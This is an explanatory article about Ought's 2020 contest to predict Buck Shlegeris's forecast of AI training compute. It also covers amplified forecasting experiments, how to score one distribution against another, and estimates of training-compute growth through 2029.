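# Ought's 2020 contest to predict Buck Shlegeris's forecast of AI training compute

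## Why did Ought ask people to predict one researcher's forecast?

In the summer of 2020 Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran a small forecasting contest about how much computation the largest machine learning training run before 2030 would use. Entrants had to predict what Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, would believe about that amount after reading the evidence other people offered and thinking about it further.

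The question was posted on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines public forecasts. Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* (2020) gives 30 June as the opening date and 26 July as the date for the answer. The training run might not take place until the end of 2029, so a contest like this could produce a result more than nine years before the event did. This mattered a good deal to Ought because its staff worked on questions whose answers nobody can check in a reasonable time.

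### Ought and the delegation of reasoning

Machine learning works best with a lot of relevant data or a quick, clear score. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) cites GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to imitate a vast body of text, and AlphaGo, which learned Go by winning and losing games. Many questions have neither. Someone deciding whether to have an operation, for example, may not learn for years, if ever, whether the advice they got was good. Ought wanted ways to train algorithms on questions like this, where feedback about the answers is difficult or impossible to get.

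A safety worry motivated the contest. Developers can easily train a system on plentiful signals, such as Ought's examples of retweets and video views, but these signals reward whatever looks appealing. A system trained this way to answer hard questions might become very good at sounding right, and its work may be too complicated for any one person to evaluate directly.

Ought's first approach was "factored cognition", which its chief executive, Andreas Stuhlmüller, described in a December 2018 post. It means splitting a hard intellectual task into pieces so small that a person can do one while knowing almost nothing about the rest. If that works, a large group of people (or, later, machines) can do together what none of them could do alone, and a supervisor can check the pieces one at a time.

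By October 2019 more than 60 participants were spending a combined 150-plus hours a week on Ought's experiments, and Ought had moved from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of experts' work. The judges in these experiments could read only 650 characters. In one study the staff wrote short structured arguments for claims about film reviews, then showed each participant a single step of an argument without the review or the other steps. Participants caught some of the bad arguments, since an argument for a false claim tends to contain an implausible step. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. Ought thought more varied evidence, larger trees of argument and different guidelines for participants would help.

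These evaluation experiments ended in late 2019 and Ought turned to forecasting, but the interest in factored cognition continued. On 22 July 2020, while the Shlegeris contest was running, Ben Pace's entry *Ought* on the forum LessWrong still described the organisation as working on factored cognition.

Ought was interested in "judgmental" forecasting, in which people rely on intuition and qualitative beliefs because the data can't support a statistical model. Ought described a rough spectrum from forecasts that algorithms handle well, such as Google's prediction of advertising revenue in 30-second steps, to judgmental ones, such as whether the US Supreme Court would overturn *Roe v. Wade*. In the *Roe* example, the forecaster breaks the question down and fills in probabilities from beliefs about the people involved. Ought wanted to help people make judgmental forecasts, and eventually to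 automate the process.

Long-range forecasts are hard to train on with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results and needs those results quickly. A forecast about 2030 can't be scored until 2030. Training a system to imitate human forecasters avoids the wait, but Ought doubted that imitation alone would make a system much better than humans. Ought saw forecasting as worth automating for its own sake, and also as a way to test methods for safely delegating thinking to machines in general.

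The tool it built for the purpose was Elicit. A user typed in a few loose beliefs, such as a probability for one range of values and a guess at the median, and the software fitted a complete probability distribution to them. The beliefs could overlap or even conflict; Elicit would display what else they implied, and the user could then correct them. Ought's *Introducing Elicit* offered this to Metaculus users as a division of labour, with people reasoning about scenarios and the machine fitting curves. Elicit also kept notes and earlier versions of each forecast, so that a forecaster could go back and find which consideration had led them astray. In time, Ought hoped, language models would suggest subquestions, look up base rates and propose whole breakdowns of a question for the user to accept or reject. (Elicit changed course later. By April 2022 Stuhlmüller was presenting it as a research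 assistant based on language models.)

### From amplification to amplified forecasting

The contest's design goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI who donated $900,000 to Ought. Christiano had proposed a way of training AI systems called iterated distillation and amplification, which starts with a person and a weak AI assistant. In the amplification step, the person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to many copies of the assistant, and combines their answers. This group is slow and uses a lot of resources, but it should do better than either the person or the assistant alone.

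In the distillation step, developers train a new assistant to give immediately the answer that the whole group would have reached. The new assistant is fast and, if the training goes well, stronger than the old one. The person then works with copies of it on harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Nobody needs an answer key at any stage, because the training target is always what the person would conclude with more help. The proposal does require that hard questions divide cleanly into smaller ones and that errors not accumulate from one round to the next. Ought's trouble with the film reviews gives some reason to doubt the first condition.

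Shlegeris had worked on the proposal himself. In 2018 he, Christiano and Dario Amodei published *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, which tried the method on small algorithmic problems. Early in 2020 he was working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations devoted to the risks of advanced AI, and he later helped to found Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The contest required someone with informed opinions on the question who would spend some hours reconsidering them, but that person didn't have to be the world's best forecaster of computing.

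In amplified forecasting, Ought's version of the idea, human helpers take the place of the AI assistants. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A named person gives an initial forecast, a probability distribution based on what they already know and believe.
2. Other people post evidence and arguments that might change the person's mind.
3. Those people, or others, predict the considered forecast, meaning the distribution the person will give after reading everything and thinking further.
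4. The person does the reading and thinking and gives the considered forecast, and the organisers compare the predictions with it.

Posting evidence corresponds to amplification. Predicting the result corresponds roughly to distillation, because it takes little effort to estimate the outcome of a process that takes much more. In the contest, people make the predictions, whereas Christiano would have trained a model to make them.

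Ought's *Competition*, the July 2020 announcement of a sister contest about a forecast by another safety researcher, Rohin Shah, gives the fullest account of the purpose. Shah was curious what he would believe if he had more evidence and arguments but still followed the principles of reasoning that a comment thread was unlikely to change. Participants supply information, but the person's way of weighing it stays fixed, so a participant who thinks the person reasons badly about AI has to account for that bad reasoning in the prediction.

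Step 4 takes the most time, and in regular use the person would mostly skip it. Ought imagined that Shah would work through the arguments in depth for one question in ten. For the other nine, he would skim the main points and adopt the predicted distribution as his own view. Suppose a careful answer takes four hours and a skim takes ten minutes. Ten questions would then take him five and a half hours instead of forty. That doesn't include the helpers' hours, and somebody has to pay the helpers or find volunteers.

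For this to work, the helpers must not know in advance which question will be evaluated in full, so that they have a reason to predict carefully every time. An earlier experiment, *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, used the same method. The organisers drew claims at random for a researcher to evaluate, so her time did not limit the number of claims that forecasters could cover.

In a related trial the same summer, Amanda Ngo and Eli Lifland of Ought offered to forecast the answer to any numerical question a stranger asked, spending up to an hour on each. They did this partly to find out what kinds of predictions people would be willing to delegate. Unlike the contest, the trial did not involve predicting a particular person's judgement.

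### Why a forecast about 2030 could have a score by July 2020

The organisers can score predictions of Shlegeris's considered forecast as soon as he has written down his distribution, by measuring how far each entrant's distribution is from his. To score ordinary forecasts about the largest training run before 2030, they would have to wait until the decade ends. Predicting Shlegeris's forecast lets forecasters find out in weeks whether they did well, try again on another question, and build up a record. It also gives Ought the quick feedback that long-range forecasting otherwise lacks.

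The drawback is that the score measures only how well entrants predict Shlegeris, so the accuracy of anyone's forecast of training compute has to be judged separately. If he is wrong about compute by a factor of a thousand, an entrant who predicts him perfectly is wrong by the same factor and still wins. The method improves forecasts of real events only to the extent that the person's considered view is more accurate than the initial one. That is plausible for someone who has read more arguments and taken more time, but it is an assumption that the contest can't be used to test before 2030.

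### Why people worried about AI forecast training compute

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the network's training compute. Forecasters are interested in training compute because it has correlated so reliably with ability. *AI scaling*, by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of more than 3,700 models going back to 1950, reports that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance.

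That regularity suggests a way to estimate when AI might become powerful enough to be dangerous. The first step is to estimate how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" system, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The second is to estimate when a developer could afford that much compute. Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines, which came out a couple of months after the contest, uses this method. As Ought described it, Cotra modelled hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress from data, and used qualitative judgement to split the question into the compute required and the compute available. Epoch AI's later *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is related to Cotra's work. Its users can adjust investment, the price of hardware, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement to get a probability of transformative AI for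 each year.

When there will be enough compute for transformative AI depends heavily on how fast the largest training run grows. Suppose a transformative system would take a million times the compute of GPT-3. The largest run would reach that level in six years if it grew tenfold every year, and in twelve if it grew tenfold every two years. Better algorithms would bring both dates forward by lowering the requirement. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022) compared the projected size of the largest run with six estimates of the compute transformative AI would need. Its median projection for 2025 met none of the six.

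The requirement is much more uncertain than the size of the largest run, because nobody has trained such a system. People can at least measure the largest run afterwards, so it is a sensible part of the problem to give to forecasters.

Training compute has since also become important to regulation. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count (2025)* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will have passed that threshold by the end of 2028. It also considers thresholds that move with the largest training run to date, such as one covering every model within a factor of ten of that run. Under such a rule, the quantity Shlegeris was forecasting would determine which models the law covers.

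### The units

Researchers count training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s instead measures a machine's speed in operations per second.

Because the totals are so large, people also measure compute in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the number of operations a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so that is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

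GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a paper about a month before the contest opened, makes a good example. It has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and it trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for every token: two to compute the network's prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Multiplying the three figures gives

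6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP,

very close to the 3.14 × 10^23 that OpenAI published. In the larger unit this comes to about 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days. A single machine running at one petaFLOP/s would have needed almost ten years, and OpenAI finished far sooner by using thousands of chips at once.

Forecasts of compute range so widely that forecasters usually work with the exponent, the power of ten, and call each factor of ten an order of magnitude. GPT-3's exponent is about 23.5 in FLOP. The European threshold is 25, one and a half orders of magnitude higher, or about 32 times GPT-3's compute. In petaFLOP/s-days, GPT-3's exponent is only 3.56, because converting from FLOP subtracts 19.94. A forecast of "12" therefore can't be interpreted without its unit. It would be a trivial calculation in FLOP, but a training run hundreds of millions of times the size of GPT-3's in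 petaFLOP/s-days.

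## How did the contest run, and what came of it?

Twenty-three people made forecasts on the Metaculus question, but none received a score because Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous", which cancels a question.

Forecasters had eight days to enter, until 8 July 2020. Shlegeris then had another 18 days to settle on his considered forecast before the answer was due. Metaculus' summary of the question gives these dates and the forecasters' combined prediction, but no unit for the prediction and no reason for the resolution. It also omits Shlegeris's initial and considered forecasts, his reasons, the time he spent, any prizes and the individual entries. Readers can therefore tell from the summary what a small crowd expected Shlegeris to say, but not whether the crowd was right or who came closest.

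### What the forecasters expected

The community prediction had a median of 12.3, so the forecasters as a group thought Shlegeris's answer was equally likely to be above or below that number. They gave a 25% chance to an answer below 9.045, a 25% chance to one above 16.41, and a 6.2% chance to one above 30, where the scale ended.

Forecasters were predicting Shlegeris's prediction, so the range from 9 to 16 doesn't directly measure their uncertainty about compute. If his final forecast had a median of 10 and a wide spread, and the question counted his median as the answer, a forecaster who knew this would enter a narrow spike at 10, however unsure Shlegeris was about the training run. The combined figures don't show whether a wide community prediction came from people not knowing what he would say, from confident people disagreeing with each other, or from some people ignoring the instruction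 and entering their own views about compute.

The 6.2% above 30 is odd, because a bell curve with the same median and upper quartile would have only about 0.2% there. There were so few forecasters that, if Metaculus averaged their distributions equally, one or two people who put nearly all their probability above 30 would be enough to produce the excess.

### The missing unit

The median of 12.3 is almost certainly an exponent in some unit larger than a FLOP. A run of 12.3 petaFLOP/s-days would have been about 300 times smaller than GPT-3's, and a run of 10^12.3 FLOP would have been far smaller still.

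PetaFLOP/s-days are the obvious candidate for the unit. Metaculus has used them elsewhere, in *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, which covers the largest run by various dates. One of its forecasts had a median of 16,980 and resolved at 13,500. But those figures are plain amounts, so they don't show what scale the 12.3 is on.

Even if the unit was petaFLOP/s-days, the exponent could be a power of ten or a natural logarithm, which is a power of about 2.718. The choice makes an enormous difference:

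| Point on the community prediction | As a power of ten | As a natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile, 9.045 | 9.6 × 10^28 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Median, 12.3 | 1.7 × 10^32 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Upper quartile, 16.41 | 2.2 × 10^36 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Top of the scale, 30 | 8.6 × 10^49 FLOP | 9.2 × 10^32 FLOP |

The first median is about 550 million times GPT-3's compute and the second is about 60 times.

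Powers of ten are the usual convention in this field, which favours the first column, but the top of the scale counts against it. At 10^12 operations per joule, roughly what a good AI chip achieved in the early 2020s, a run of 8.6 × 10^49 FLOP would take all the energy the Sun gives off in about 7,000 years. Anyone who had worked this out probably wouldn't give a 6.2% chance to Shlegeris predicting something even larger. Still, people often pay little attention to the far end of a distribution. Some may also have mixed up the units, because an exponent of 12.3 in petaFLOP/s-days becomes 32.2 in FLOP, just past the end of the scale. This evidence doesn't settle the matter, and the 12.3 shouldn't be quoted as an amount of compute until someone confirms the unit.

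### The ambiguous resolution

The question could have been labelled "Ambiguous" even if Shlegeris produced a considered forecast, because his forecast may not have fit the question. A Metaculus question of this type needs a single number. Unless the rules said which number to take from his distribution (its median, for example), the organisers could have had his full answer and still been unable to resolve the question. That would be an easily fixed drafting mistake.

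If Shlegeris ran out of time, that would be more serious for amplified forecasting, because nobody can score the predictions without his answer. Either explanation fits what Metaculus shows.

Whatever went wrong with the Shlegeris contest, Ought kept using the format. On 28 July, two days after Shlegeris's answer was due, Ngo and Lifland offered to make forecasts for strangers in *Delegate a Forecast* (2020), which mentioned that a contest to predict Rohin Shah's forecast was already running on LessWrong. Ought did publish Shah's considered forecast and name a winner in that contest.

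## Can other people predict what someone will think after more research?

Two small experiments suggest that people can predict, at least roughly, what someone will think after more research. In one, LessWrong users tried to predict a single forecast by Rohin Shah. In the other, two groups of forecasters tried to predict a researcher's verdicts on claims about economic history.

### Rohin Shah's forecast

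Shah asked when a majority of AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) He defined this using an imaginary survey of the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia. Among those whose work relates to AGI, he would count the ones who understand the safety community's main worries and agree that at least one needs solving before anyone builds superintelligent AI. The answer is the year in which they reach half of that group, or "after 2100" if they never do.

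Ought ran the contest from 21 to 31 July 2020. Shah spent about 30 minutes on his initial forecast and posted his reasoning. He guessed that human-level AI was about 20 years away, that some alarming failure would probably happen a few years before it, and that researchers would take one to ten years after the failure to change their minds. So if a majority ever agreed, it would most likely take about 20 years. He assigned a 35% probability to "after 2100 or never" and 0.1% to a majority agreeing already.

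There were two $200 prizes, one for the entry closest to Shah's considered forecast and one for arguments. For the second, Shah would rate each comment from 0 to 5 by how much it changed his thinking, and Ought would draw a winner at random, with higher-rated comments more likely to win. Shah stayed out of the discussion until the contest closed. He had set aside two to five hours for the considered forecast, which gave 3% to "already" and 40% to "after 2100 or never".

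Ethan Perez, a machine learning researcher, won the prediction prize by adjusting Shah's initial forecast. He quadrupled the probability for 2020–2022, raised 2023–2032 by 20% and 2033–2040 by 15%, and cut everything later by 10%. Elicit then rescaled the total to 100%. Perez assumed that Shah wouldn't change his mind much, and he based the size of each change on the number of comments favoring that direction and the votes they had received.

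Perez himself thought Shah's forecast should be about five years later, because researchers who work on language or vision rarely think about safety and he expected them to remain a majority. But the other comments were more optimistic than Shah, so Perez predicted that Shah would become more optimistic.

Perez wrongly expected Shah to lower his probability for "after 2100 or never", though. Going by the rough figures in Shah's reasoning, Perez's adjustments leave it at about 31%, while Shah raised it to 40%. Perez came closest partly because the other entrants had cut that probability even more.

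### How to score one distribution against another

Ought measured closeness with KL divergence. To compute it, divide the possible answers into bins. In each bin, let p be the probability from a reference distribution and q the probability from the distribution under test. Then

KL divergence = the sum, over all bins, of p × ln(p / q).

The result is zero if the distributions match and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The order matters, because swapping p and q gives a different number. Here is the calculation for Shah's two forecasts, with three bins:

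| Bin | Initial | Considered | Considered as p, initial as q | Initial as p, considered as q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already | 0.1% | 3% | 0.102 | −0.003 |
| Between now and 2100 | 64.9% | 57% | −0.074 | 0.084 |
| After 2100 or never | 35% | 40% | 0.053 | −0.047 |
| Total, in nats | | | 0.081 | 0.034 |

The first bin changed by the fewest percentage points, but its contribution to the first calculation is larger than the total, because 3% is thirty times 0.1%. If Shah had started with 1% there and 64% in the middle, the total would have been 0.020, about three quarters lower. He said afterwards that 0.1% was "way too confident", and until he reread his notes he thought he had meant 1%.

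Ought didn't say which order it would use. Putting the considered forecast first seems the natural choice, since it heavily penalises an entrant for almost ruling out something that Shah takes seriously. The order might even determine whether Perez did better than an entrant who copied the initial forecast. If Perez's fourfold increase also applied to "already", his three bins would be about 0.4%, 68.6% and 31%. He would then score 0.057 against the copy's 0.081 with the considered forecast first, and 0.040 against 0.034 in the reverse order. Lower scores are better, so he would beat the copy only with the considered forecast first.

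This reconstruction is rough because its three bins leave out all of Perez's adjustments to the forecast between 2020 and 2100, which may have helped. But Ought announced the winner without giving any scores, and it's hard to say how well the method worked without knowing whether the best entry was more accurate than predicting no change.

### Elizabeth Van Nostrand's verdicts

The experiment in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* did include that comparison. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in popular books, chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Europe. One was that pre-industrial Britain's legal climate was more favourable to industrialisation than the continent's. For each claim, she spent three minutes making an initial forecast of how likely she would think it was to be true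 after ten more hours of research. She gave each forecast as a probability distribution.

Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude about each claim after working on it for about 45 minutes, and wrote comments explaining why. She picked eight of the ten claims at random and spent six hours on them.

The organisers wanted her to benefit from the forecasters' research without being swayed by their opinions, so they first gave her an edited list of the comments that kept the facts and sources but omitted the probabilities and judgements. Once she had settled on her eight answers, they showed her everything, including the predictions, and let her revise, but she didn't change any of her answers.

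The 19 forecasters in the main group, some of them very experienced, came mostly from a mailing list with links to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. The organisers averaged their predictions and scored the average on a logarithmic scale where zero is perfect. The average scored about −0.5, compared with about −4 for Van Nostrand's own initial forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster would score roughly −0.5 for giving the correct answer a 70% chance and roughly −4 for giving it 5%.

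A second group, recruited from an online platform for paid microtasks, also scored around −4. Forecasting skill may not explain the difference between the groups, because these workers also had less time and weren't told whose judgement they were predicting. The organisers added this group only after the original experiment was over. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped for about 80–90% of the experiment's length, so the gap between them is uncertain.

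The predictions were good, but the organisers estimated that getting an answer from the 19 forecasters cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, not counting the organisers' own time setting everything up. They put the benefit-cost ratio at about 0.73, so a dollar spent on the forecasters bought about 73 cents' worth of what Van Nostrand would have provided.

Nineteen forecasters were probably far too many. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports that most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question. If costs rise in proportion to the number of forecasters, two would cost about 13% as much as Van Nostrand, which would make the method look cheap. But the first person to predict was usually also one of the best, so two forecasters picked at random might do much worse. Later forecasters could also see the earlier predictions and may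 have stuck too close to them.

The organisers also suggested that most of the value may have come from adding uncertainty. Van Nostrand's three-minute forecasts may have been too narrow, in which case averaging them with two or three others would fix most of the problem. Shah's forecast also widened, with probability moving from the middle to both ends. People who write distributions in a hurry tend to make them too confident, and a helper can correct for that without knowing much about the subject.

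### Predicting stubbornness

An entrant can do well in a contest like this by knowing how reluctant someone is to change their mind. Perez assumed such reluctance. Another entrant predicted small changes for the same reason, and remarked that some others were predicting huge updates that didn't seem likely. Shah's replies after the contest support them both. He had already thought of many of the points people raised, and he found it hard to update when told that a familiar consideration mattered. He said a probability from the commenter would have been easier to use.

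This isn't necessarily a fault in the method, because Shah can skip four hours of reading if he learns that it would leave his forecast roughly unchanged. But he could also skip the reading and keep his initial forecast for free, so the helpers are worth paying only when their predictions are closer than that forecast to what he would think after the reading.

Van Nostrand's forecasters beat her initial forecasts by a wide margin, which they couldn't have done by predicting no change. A harder test would be to widen each initial forecast by a fixed rule and see whether people can beat the result. Neither experiment ran this test, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from evidence about the claims.

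### Agreement and truth

The estimate of the forecasters' value depends on the assumption that Van Nostrand was unbiased. The organisers treated the average of her final distribution as the true answer and gave the forecasters credit for getting close to it. To check her consistency, they had her spend three more hours on each of two claims and, a week later, reread her notes on the others and answer again. Her answers barely changed, which makes her a reliable target but doesn't rule out bias.

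The main group may also have shared some of her mistakes. People who read the same blogs and distrust the same conventional wisdom tend to agree whether or not they are right. Shared mistakes would raise the group's score and make the outsiders look worse, but they seem unlikely to account for most of a gap this large.

Defenders of amplified forecasting can reply that someone who would have trusted Van Nostrand after 45 minutes of research loses little by trusting a good prediction of what she would conclude. That seems right, but it makes the choice of person very important. Checking that choice requires questions with known answers that the person hasn't seen, to measure whether their considered forecasts are closer to the truth than their initial ones. Neither experiment could do this, because historians still argue about claims like the one on Britain's legal climate, and nobody is likely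 to run Shah's survey of 2,000 researchers.

### Influencing the target

Entrants in the Shah contest could change the forecast they were trying to predict, which is mostly how the method is supposed to work. For example, Perez's comment about language and vision researchers was new to Shah, who accepted that it should lower his probability for the next five to ten years.

The predictions can bias the result if they influence the person whose view is being predicted. Shah's thread contained links to people's entries alongside their arguments. If he moved towards the entries because so many people seemed to agree, the entrants would look better at predicting his view than they were.

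Giving Van Nostrand edited comments was a good defence against this, and her refusal to change any answer after seeing the predictions suggests that they had little influence on her once she had decided. But the forecasters still chose which facts she saw, and those facts had presumably shaped their predictions. The organisers recognised this possible source of bias, which they could measure by giving her no comments for some claims.

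The prizes can also distort the predictions. Witkowski et al. (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that when only the best forecaster wins anything, people can often improve their chances by reporting more extreme beliefs than they hold. One entrant in the Shah contest said they were aiming for first place rather than the best expected accuracy. Van Nostrand's forecasters had less reason to gamble, because each got a base payment plus a bonus proportional to how far they beat the group's average. But that scheme gave them a reason to withhold good information, since sharing it would improve the average.

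### How much two experiments can prove

The Shah contest would have had a winner even if every entry had been poor, and a single forecast can't separate skill from luck. Van Nostrand's eight claims are better evidence, but they came from one book and one evaluator. The organisers called this work an "exploration" and made several decisions along the way, such as doubling the payments after seeing the results because the scoring had been too harsh. They presented it as an existence proof, and it's fairly convincing as one, because a group of outsiders predicted a researcher's conclusions much better than her own first guesses did.

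Ought imagined Shah evaluating only one question in ten, which would save the most work, but neither experiment tested this. The contest had one question, which Shah evaluated, and Van Nostrand evaluated eight of her ten. If only one question in ten is fully evaluated, a $200 prize is worth a tenth as much to an entrant on average, so Ought would have to offer $2,000 to keep the same incentive. The evaluator would spend fewer hours, but the average prize money per question would stay the same, so the method is worthwhile only if the time saved is worth more than the prize money.

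## How do the 2020 forecasts compare with the growth of training compute?

The largest training run on record used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. If the record keeps growing at the same rate, the largest run before 2030 will use about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, a million times GPT-3's compute. Nobody can settle the question until the end of 2029, but several other forecasts from the early 2020s have already turned out too low.

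### The record since GPT-3

The table shows the main steps in the record. The figures for GPT-4, Gemini and Grok 3 are Epoch AI estimates from its mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A later Epoch AI overview lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

| Model and developer | Release | FLOP | Exponent in petaFLOP/s-days | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3.56 | OpenAI's own number |
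| GPT-4, OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5.39 | Secondhand reports of hardware and training time |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.76 | Benchmark scores and hardware details |
| Grok 3, xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 6.73 | Hardware, training time and xAI's statements |
| Grok 4, xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 6.76 | Assumed scale-up from Grok 3 |

Metaculus' questions about the largest training run by various dates partly fill the gap before GPT-4. The first resolved at 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the next at 31,700 petaFLOP/s-days, or 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

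From GPT-3 to Grok 4, record training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports growth of about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. It fits a line through the leading language models of each period, while the 4.2-fold figure compares only two record-holders. GPT-3 was far ahead of most models of its time, so measuring from it gives a lower growth rate.

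### Estimating runs that companies don't describe

Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how outsiders work it out. If a developer gives the size of the model and the amount of data, Epoch AI calculates the compute as six operations per parameter per token, the same rule that works for GPT-3.

If only the hardware is known, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, usually 30–50%. OpenAI said, for example, that it trained an image model called ImageGPT for about 2,500 days of one V100 chip's time. The V100 can do 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, so at 30% utilisation the run comes to

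2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. It fits curves relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that would produce the unknown model's scores. Epoch AI checked this method by hiding known figures and estimating them, and was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for "reasoning" models, which also use a lot of compute while answering, so their scores may reflect something besides training.

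Epoch AI labels its figures by how uncertain they are. The 90% interval is a factor of three either way for a "confident" estimate, ten for a "likely" one and about 31 for a "speculative" one.

The Grok 4 figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the run would have used 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 30–50% utilisation. Reaching 5 × 10^26 would require 57%. xAI may have used a faster, less precise number format for part of the run, or one of the estimates may be slightly wrong. Grok 3 and Grok 4 are too close to say confidently which used more compute.

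Reinforcement learning makes the comparison harder because Epoch AI's main figure for training compute may leave out some or all of it. Developers pretrain a language model on huge amounts of data, then often use reinforcement learning to improve it on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The main figure covers pretraining, including that of any base model the developer built on. Fine-tuning compute has its own column, and DataHub's copy of the database also has a separate column for post-training compute.

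This omission used to be trivial, but Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Still, if reinforcement learning doubled a run's total compute, the exponent would rise by only 0.3, which is small compared with the disagreements between forecasters.

### Does Grok 4 still hold the record?

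Grok 4 came out 17 months ago. If the record had kept growing 4.2-fold a year since then, it would now be almost 4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than seven times Grok 4's training compute. Either growth has slowed or somebody has done a larger training run that Epoch AI hasn't recorded.

There is some evidence that developers chose to limit training compute. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, probably because scaling up the later stages of training would have delayed the release. Epoch expected OpenAI to reverse this with GPT-6. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using their compute for experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long training run. Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals, which weakened the case for larger models.

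But developers had the hardware for something larger. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete around 70 GPT-4-sized training runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's took. A single run using all that capacity would use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, three times as much as Grok 4's.

According to the blogger alby13's *Hyper Scaling AI Large Language Models* (2026), Elon Musk announced in April 2026 that xAI was training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. Training compute also depends on the amount of data and on how many parameters the model uses for each token. Forecasters also expected a larger run. In December 2025 the consensus in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave an 81% chance that a US organisation would train a model with at least 10^27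 FLOP before June 2027.

Epoch AI's overview may be out of date, since the data centre it lists as the largest has less than half the capacity of the current largest. Someone has probably trained a model with more compute than Grok 4 used by now, but there is no figure for a larger run to put in the table.

### Extrapolating to the end of 2029

GPT-3 and Grok 4 came out 5.1 years apart, and about 4.5 years separate Grok 4 from the end of 2029. The annual growth factor is

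(5 × 10^26 / 3.14 × 10^23)^(1/5.1) ≈ 4.2,

and continuing at that rate gives

5 × 10^26 × 4.2^4.5 ≈ 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

The interval of four- to sixfold growth would give anything from 2.5 × 10^29 to 1.5 × 10^30.

If Grok 4 is still the largest run, growth since GPT-3 averages only 3.1-fold a year up to December 2026. Continuing at that rate would give about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, a twentieth of the first figure. Uncertainty about the runs companies have already done therefore matters as much as uncertainty about future ones.

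### Limits on chips, power, time and money

A training run of 3 × 10^29 FLOP lasting 100 days at 40% utilisation would need roughly 90 million H100s or their equivalent. Epoch AI puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million. The largest planned site it lists, Meta's Hyperion, should reach 3.7 million in January 2028.

Going from 1.5 million to 3.7 million by then means doubling about every 11 months. At that pace, the largest site would have about 14 million H100-equivalents in September 2029, about the latest a 100-day run could start and still finish before 2030. That run could use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If it returned to that pace, the same calculation would give 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP, half the extrapolated figure. Developers could make up the difference by spreading a run across several sites, running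 it for longer or using less precise numbers.

Developers can increase training compute by making runs longer, but only up to a point. A developer who trains for too long gets a model built on old chips and methods, and would have done better to start later. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, and estimates that longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If that third disappeared at the start of 2027 and nothing replaced it, growth would fall from 4.2-fold to about 2.6-fold a year. The largest run before 2030 would then be about 7 × 10^28 FLOP.

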